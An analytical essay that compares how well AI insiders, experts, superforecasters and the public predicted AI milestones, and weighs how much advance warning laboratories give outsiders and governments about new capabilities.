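The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school students. It is a good test of forecasts because people gave numerical odds years in advance and the result was clear. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, reaching the gold medal standard.

In late 2021 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but it happened, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. If we take the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a modest shift for a dispute about how AI will transform the world.

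In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered a similar question in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament about threats to humanity. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters had given the olympiad result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The tournament also covered three tests of language models, MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

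| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected.

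We have less evidence of what people in the laboratories expected. When OpenAI announced its result, its researcher Noam Brown said that the techniques were new and that the score had surprised many people at the company. Even OpenAI's own researchers evidently needed to know about that particular project to see the result coming.

Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's system, recalled predicting in 2021, as a doctoral student and an outsider, that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025. He had thought other forecasters were too optimistic. MATH is much easier than the olympiad, and Wei later helped prove his own forecast wrong as an insider at OpenAI.

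DeepMind's staff had a stronger reason to expect gold, because their system had missed it by one point in July 2024. But DeepMind published that score, so outsiders could also have expected gold a year ahead.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

The most recent attempt to compare insiders with outsiders is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

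Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these findings support his view. But he also judges his own forecasts harshly. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take mathematicians hours or days. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

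| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

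Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that add the same number of points each year will be too low once a score starts to climb.

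Hardly anyone predicted how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey, the latest in the series that Grace began. The median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted this.

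The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been less pessimistic. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and 81% works out at about 10% a year. Neither forecast ruled out a solution in 2026, but anyone relying on them would have been surprised by one.

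Todd suggests, roughly, that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. At the upper end of that range, the event could have taken three times as long as they said. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast erred in the other direction, by a factor of four or five, allowing four to five years for something that took 13 months. The leaders were more accurate than Todd, but by less than "slightly too optimistic" implies.

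### Private results

Insiders may do better simply because they see results first. A survey by AI Digest, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), came close to testing this by accident, because OpenAI announced its new o3 model while the survey was open, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

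Anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's scores could have beaten most of the earlier respondents without any special forecasting skill. Those respondents were in much the same position as the professionals who judged AlphaGo by its October games. The insiders' advantage disappears when the result becomes public. In o3's case, the outsiders who answered early had underestimated progress by about a year.

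But private results don't explain why some outsiders did so much better than others. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff report ranking 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, had left OpenAI by then. He came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement.

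Insiders also disagree with one another, even with access to private results. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Hassabis said human-level AI might come in five to ten years. All three could see unpublished results, though from different laboratories, and their dates were up to ten years apart.

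### Closeness to the work

Experts may also understand the technology better than generalists, even when both see the same public results. The 2022 tournament supports this, since the experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But across all 38 questions the institute could score, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The superforecasters have since caught up with the experts. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for eight-hour tasks of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates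 of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts had.

All three groups expected the record to reach three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The groups' forecasts had largely converged, but progress was still faster than they expected.

In the panel's first three rounds, the institute found no systematic differences among the forecasts of AI industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between groups were statistically significant, not far above the 5% that chance would produce.

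That seems to be evidence against an insider advantage, but it is weak evidence because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies. If those 20 had expected 10 percentage points more progress than the other industry respondents, they would have raised the industry average by only 2.6 points. The institute would need to report their forecasts separately to show whether insiders forecast differently. Some of the 20 may also not have known about their own company's most advanced projects, like the OpenAI staff who were surprised by the olympiad result.

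### Optimism in a fast period

Company leaders may have done well because they are optimists and AI happened to advance quickly. Someone who always predicted fast progress would have looked like a good forecaster in 2025 and 2026 without any special knowledge.

The 2022 tournament offers a useful check, because it also covered climate technology, where progress was slow.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
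|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This suggests that people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which would explain why experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate overall. The two fields had different experts, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual was too optimistic about everything.

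The staff of the AI Futures Project show the same tendency on a smaller scale. They beat most people at forecasting AI's results on a test of hacking skill, where AI improved faster than the typical forecast. But two of them did worst at forecasting results on a test of AI research tasks, and the third on a test of fixing real software faults, because they expected too much progress. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as forecast, and Todd gives a more recent estimate of 70 to 90%. At the pace Todd estimates, developments expected within 12 months would take 13 to 17 months. Even so, Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

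In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such formulas. But the result supports Brundage's view that explicit models generally beat intuition, and company leaders' forecasts should be held to the same test. To show that the leaders' success came from knowledge, somebody would have to score all their forecasts against the recent trend, including forecasts from slower years.

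### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, of which only a forecast of olympiad gold was correct. The other four had all been too fast:

- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
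- **Dario Amodei** had expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.
- **Elon Musk** had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about insiders in general. But all four misses came from people who worked at AI companies or, in Hinton's case, part-time at Google, so they are a reason to temper Todd's favourable verdict.

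Three of the four misses also concern work that people were supposed to hand over to AI. An insider at a laboratory may know how well a model reads a scan, but may know less than a hospital manager about how soon hospitals will trust it or who will be liable for its mistakes. Hassabis's forecast about phone assistants went wrong in a similar way.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change. Todd's results partly support them. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026, though most of them badly underestimated the technology itself.

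But other measures of AI's spread exceeded the forecasts. People used AI for more of their work than the panel had expected, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' revenue forecast about five months early. Companies can evidently start paying for a new tool long before it shows up in national statistics.

The two groups' forecasts about employment can be checked over the next few years. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The median expert on the institute's panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

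## How much warning can people outside the laboratories expect?

Insiders' knowledge, such as o3's scores before their release, helps other people prepare only if it reaches them before a capability exists or somebody uses it. Warning time runs from when outsiders have good reason to expect a capability until it exists or somebody uses it. The insider lead is the time from when insiders become confident of a result until the public learns of it.

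### Four dates for each result

AlphaGo needs two columns below, because DeepMind kept the win over Fan Hui secret for months but played Lee Sedol in public.

| | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence was good enough | December 2014 at the earliest | 27 January 2016 | Not before the announcement |
| Insiders became confident | By 9 October 2015 | Mid-January to 12 March 2016 | 21 November 2019 to about May 2020 |
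| The result existed | 9 October 2015 | 12 March 2016 | Summer 2020 |
| The public heard | 27 January 2016 | 12 March 2016 | 30 November 2020 |
| **Warning time** | 0 to 10 months | About 6 weeks | None |
| **Insider lead** | At least 110 days | 0 to 8 weeks | 6 to 12 months |

The December 2014 date is the most doubtful. Papers from DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh gave outsiders a reason to expect much stronger Go programs, but neither included a date. Early the next year, Bowling forecast five years at most, which was about as precise as a careful outsider could be. Outsiders had no evidence that a professional would lose soon until DeepMind announced that one had lost, so the warning time may have been zero.

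Insiders had a lead of at least 110 days on the Fan Hui match, or more than a year if Silver's early conviction that victory was inevitable counts as confidence. The announcement coincided with the paper's publication in *Nature*, so the time it normally takes to publish a scientific paper probably explains part of the delay.

The match in Seoul ran from 9 to 15 March, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and AlphaGo won the deciding third game on 12 March. AlphaGo's ratings suggest it had overtaken Lee four to eight weeks earlier. But the team couldn't be sure how it would do against a player of his strength, so insiders may not have known any sooner than outsiders that it would win.

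Journalists received CASP's press release on AlphaFold 2 under an embargo that lifted at half past three on 30 November 2020. The public had no warning before AlphaFold 2 existed. But DeepMind didn't release the program's code until July 2021, so other scientists heard about it more than seven months before they could run it.

A government science adviser would have needed a different source for warning of each result. The adviser would have had to read the 2014 papers to expect a professional's defeat in 2015. Lee's defeat was easier to anticipate, because DeepMind disclosed AlphaGo's games and announced the match six weeks ahead. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reported Lee saying he had heard that the program was getting stronger. Neither papers nor disclosure would have given the adviser the right date for AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi's forecasts gave useful warning of where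 the field was going, but their dates were at least two years too late.

### How governments reacted to AlphaGo

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as saying that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock" the country had "learned the importance of AI before it is too late".

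Her words are good evidence that AlphaGo affected the timing, but officials could hardly have drawn up the whole programme in two days. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports spending of 1 trillion won over five years. It also says that several companies were setting up a research centre near Seoul and that the science ministry promised to fund the centre's main projects. The match probably brought forward or enlarged existing plans. The money didn't put South Korea in the lead, and analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* thought its innovators were still far behind those of China and the United States.

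China took longer. Its State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). That was 16 months after Lee's defeat and two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The plan's aim was to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and to lead the world by 2030.

There is less evidence that AlphaGo prompted this plan than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) called the Go defeats a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and credited the idea to the *New York Times*. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also relied on the *Times*, which had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. The professors said only that the defeats had played a role.

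The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) likewise said that AlphaGo had "in part" catalysed the decision. It also pointed out that the plan resembled the state-backed "China Brain" project that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed in March 2015, a year before the match in Seoul. By 2017 the country had plenty of other reasons to be interested in AI. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes many AI conferences, chatbot start-ups and companies eager to show off self-driving cars. AlphaGo may have helped people like Li win support for ideas they were already promoting.

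Both governments responded by spending more on AI, and the public needed no protection from a Go program, so the two cases don show whether officials would use a warning to protect people. They do suggest how much notice a government needs, since hearing about Fan Hui's defeat 110 days sooner would have made little difference to a plan that appeared 16 months after the match with Lee.

### Do insiders still have long notice?

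The AlphaFold team had months to get used to its own results. Some teams in 2026 had days.

The Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually exact timetable. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones.

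About 100 of the agents spent about 50 hours on an easier relative of the problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. They solved it, which OpenAI says "surprised us". OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. A different model took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check. OpenAI published it on 8 September.

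Even if the staff became confident as soon as they saw the Euler result, on 3 or 4 September, they were at most five days ahead of the public. They couldn't have tested the model a month earlier, because its training hadn't begun. They may have expected a lot from it, but the choice of problem came from a mistaken rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

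Six weeks later, two laboratories reached the same result at almost the same time. In 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether any assignment of true or false to *n* variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. There are $2^n$ assignments to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, although a cleverer one could reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

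An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October, without human input. It produced 14 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), about 9,000 times fewer than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents had used on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic had a ten-day lead over the public, which learned on 26 October that the hypothesis was false, when OpenAI released its own refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic posted its paper the next day.

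People outside the laboratories did not need time to prepare for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, because it would not solve problems faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result mattered to outsiders mainly as evidence of how well AI could now do research.

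Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that proved very good at hacking, had more practical consequences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early signs in training worried the company, so it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws and that only selected organisations would get access, to let them fix their systems first.

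| Result | Insiders had strong evidence | The public heard | Insider lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 24 February 2026 | 7 April | About 6 weeks |
| Navier–Stokes | 3–5 September 2026 | 8 September | 3 to 5 days |
| 3-SAT | 16 October 2026 | 26 October | 10 days |

These leads are much shorter than AlphaFold 2's, but they don't all measure the same thing. A proof is a single result that a strong enough model may find within days of being asked, while hacking is an ability of the model that its builders can watch develop. The laboratories also chose which successes to publish and supplied most of the dates, so a slower effort still under way would be missing from the table.

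Outsiders had some warning in 2026. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had "unexpectedly" improved a long-standing result related to it. That gave a careful reader less than four weeks to conclude that a Millennium Prize problem might be solved.

The public evidence on hacking went back further. The British government's AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, suggests that people had been "sleeping on" the trend until Mythos drew their attention to it.

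Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far the model departed from that trend in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An outsider who had extended the trend perfectly would therefore have expected such a model in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the ends of that interval.

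Seven months is much less than the four or five years by which AlphaGo beat the faster of its two trends, but AI was improving at hacking much more quickly than programs had improved at Go. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI's hacking ability was doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that pace, it would more than triple in seven months (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4), though the British measure and Epoch AI's index may not track quite the same skills.

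### Ways to pass insiders' knowledge on

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary. The order covers only models that cross a threshold of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency determines using classified tests.

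The rule would not have covered AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2. If a similar rule had applied to every important result, with the 30 days ending at the public announcement, officials would have heard of Fan Hui's defeat on 28 December 2015, 80 days after DeepMind learned of it. They would have heard of AlphaFold 2 on 31 October 2020, five to eleven months after its builders became confident. Officials would have had about a quarter of the insiders' lead time for AlphaGo and 8 to 16% of it for AlphaFold 2.

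A longer period would have helped. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, which some people in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. Ninety days would have covered most of AlphaGo's 110-day lead and a quarter to a half of AlphaFold 2's.

A long period of government access can also delay the people who most need a model. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If "several" means three, they started about three weeks after Anthropic's own staff. Giving the government a full 30 days of access first would have delayed the partners' work on fixing software.

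The public may not learn what officials are told. The administration reportedly finalised the rules for early access in August but didn't publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules covered. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued to see them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

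**Reports on internal models.** California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so DeepMind would have had nothing to report about a Go program or a protein model.

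The quarterly schedule would have worked well for the older cases if the law had covered them. Any period of 110 days contains at least one quarterly reporting date, and AlphaFold 2's lead would have contained two to four. The schedule works badly for the newer cases because their leads are shorter. If a result arrives at a random point in a 91-day cycle, the chance that a report falls due before the public hears is 42/91, or 46%, for a 42-day lead like Mythos Preview's. The chance is 11% for a ten-day lead and about 3 to 5% for the three to five days of Navier–Stokes. A rule that required a report within days of a surprising test result would avoid this problem, but it would need a definition of "surprising".

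European rules tie disclosure more to computing power and sale. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 calculations to train. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks companies for a detailed safety report by the time they put such a model on the European market. If a laboratory only uses a model internally, officials could therefore know the model's size but little about its abilities.

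The size of AlphaFold 2's training run would not have alerted outsiders to it. If 200 graphics chips, the upper end of DeepMind's estimate, each ran for three weeks at 10^14 calculations a second, the total would be 200 × 10^14 × 1.8 million, or about 4 × 10^22 calculations. That is about 250 times too small to trigger the European notice, even if a protein model counted as general-purpose.

**Whistleblowing.** SB 53 also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. This helps when a company hides something dangerous, but neither of DeepMind's teams had any danger or wrongdoing to report. When Tunyasuvunakool saw AlphaFold 2's results in November 2019, they were so good that she thought she had made a mistake. An employee in her position has no grounds for whistleblowing, though the information might be just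 what a forecaster needs.

Laboratories could ask their researchers every few months how likely they think specified results are, and give the answers to an independent body. Anthropic already includes an internal survey in its evidence on what Mythos Preview could do without human help, though questions about a finished model are easier to answer than questions about the next one.

Of the four routes, staff forecasts would have given the best warning of AlphaFold 2. In early 2019, researchers would probably have put a low chance on a median score above 90, since they were struggling to beat their old system. Their estimates would probably have risen by early 2020, most of a year before the announcement. The gain is less clear for AlphaGo, because the team's predictions varied widely even on the eve of the match with Lee. An average of them would still have been more informative to outsiders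 than DeepMind's public "50-50". Forecasts from July 2026 would have given little warning about Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI's researchers hadn't begun the project and the easier Euler result surprised them when it came.

### The case against early warnings

Laboratories have some good reasons for secrecy. DeepMind could have announced in November 2019 that AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy, but outsiders would have had only its word for it. Waiting for CASP's blind test delayed the news but made the claim more credible.

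An early warning also reaches competitors. OpenAI executives told Axios that the company committed "millions of dollars" to the Millennium Prize problems after hearing a mistaken rumour about what other people had solved. South Korea and China both responded to AlphaGo by trying to catch up. A confidential report to officials is less likely to reach competitors than a public one, but it leaves everyone else uninformed.

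A laboratory's commercial interest gives people a reason to distrust the warnings it does make public. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview a marketing stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a similar complaint that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model nobody else could evaluate.

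Epoch AI's review supports only part of Anthropic's warning. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage at finding them was uncertain. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but heavy spending on searches could explain much of the increase. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI published its review 65 days after Anthropic's announcement and two days after Anthropic had released a successor. Sceptics were right to want an independent check, but one appeared too late to help anyone decide how to prepare for the original model.

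Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false, provided that preparing costs much less than the damage it would prevent. If preparing costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the damage is above 10%. At exactly 10%, nine warnings in ten are false and the policy breaks even. The policy is politically difficult because an official who follows it must defend nine apparent mistakes for every success. Insiders' poor record on distant milestones would make that harder.

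Officials may also wait for certainty. AlphaGo had been the favourite on forecasting websites since early February 2016, but Park announced South Korea's programme only after Lee had lost. In 2026 the American government made nearly the opposite mistake. Within two weeks of signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system arbitrary and suggested that a feud with Anthropic had more to do with the ban than fear of the model did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that voluntary testing had become compulsory approval.

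Agreeing beforehand on what officials will do at a given level of risk would make delay and improvisation less likely. The June order provides for a threshold, but the tests behind it are classified, so outsiders can't tell how capable a model must be to draw the government's attention.
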